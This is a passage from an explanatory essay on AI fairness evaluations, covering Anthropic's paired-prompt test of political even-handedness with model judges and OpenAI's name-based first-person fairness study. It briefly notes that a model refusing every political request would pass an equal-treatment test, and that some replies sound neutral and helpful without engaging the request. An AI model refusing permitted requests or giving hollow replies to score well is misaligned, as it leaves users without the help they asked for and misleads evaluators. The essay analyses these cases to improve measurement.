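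Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states a definition in which the model should treat opposing political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The test sends pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite sides, and a model grades the replies. AINews lists three measures: even-handedness, whether a reply acknowledges opposing perspectives, and refusals. Reporting refusals separately is a good structural decision because a model that refused every political request would treat both sides alike and so pass a test of equal treatment, just as a system that insults everyone equally satisfies fair equality of chances.

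Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores ranging from 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4, with Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94 percent. Claude was also the judge, and models often favor outputs from their own family. Any such favoritism was too weak to put Claude first, since two competitors scored higher.

Differences in how the judges applied the definition caused more trouble than favoritism did. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5 as a second judge. The two judges disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. Anthropic's definition includes equal engagement, so in those cases GPT-5 was applying a narrower definition.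 Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether the judge counts engagement, which the percentages alone don't show.

First-person fairness concerns the person using the system instead of the people it writes about. OpenAI's original study examined whether ChatGPT's replies depend on the user's name, using three metrics, two genders, four races and ethnicities, 66 tasks and nine domains. Its components and limits are therefore fairly explicit. The study relies mainly on English, binary gender and common American names, and not all users tell ChatGPT their name.

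With 66 tasks, the rule for combining results matters a lot. Suppose harmful stereotypes appear in 0.1 percent of replies for 65 of the tasks and in 5 percent for writing job references. The average is about 0.17 percent, which looks reassuring, but an employer who uses the model only for references would get them at almost 30 times that rate.
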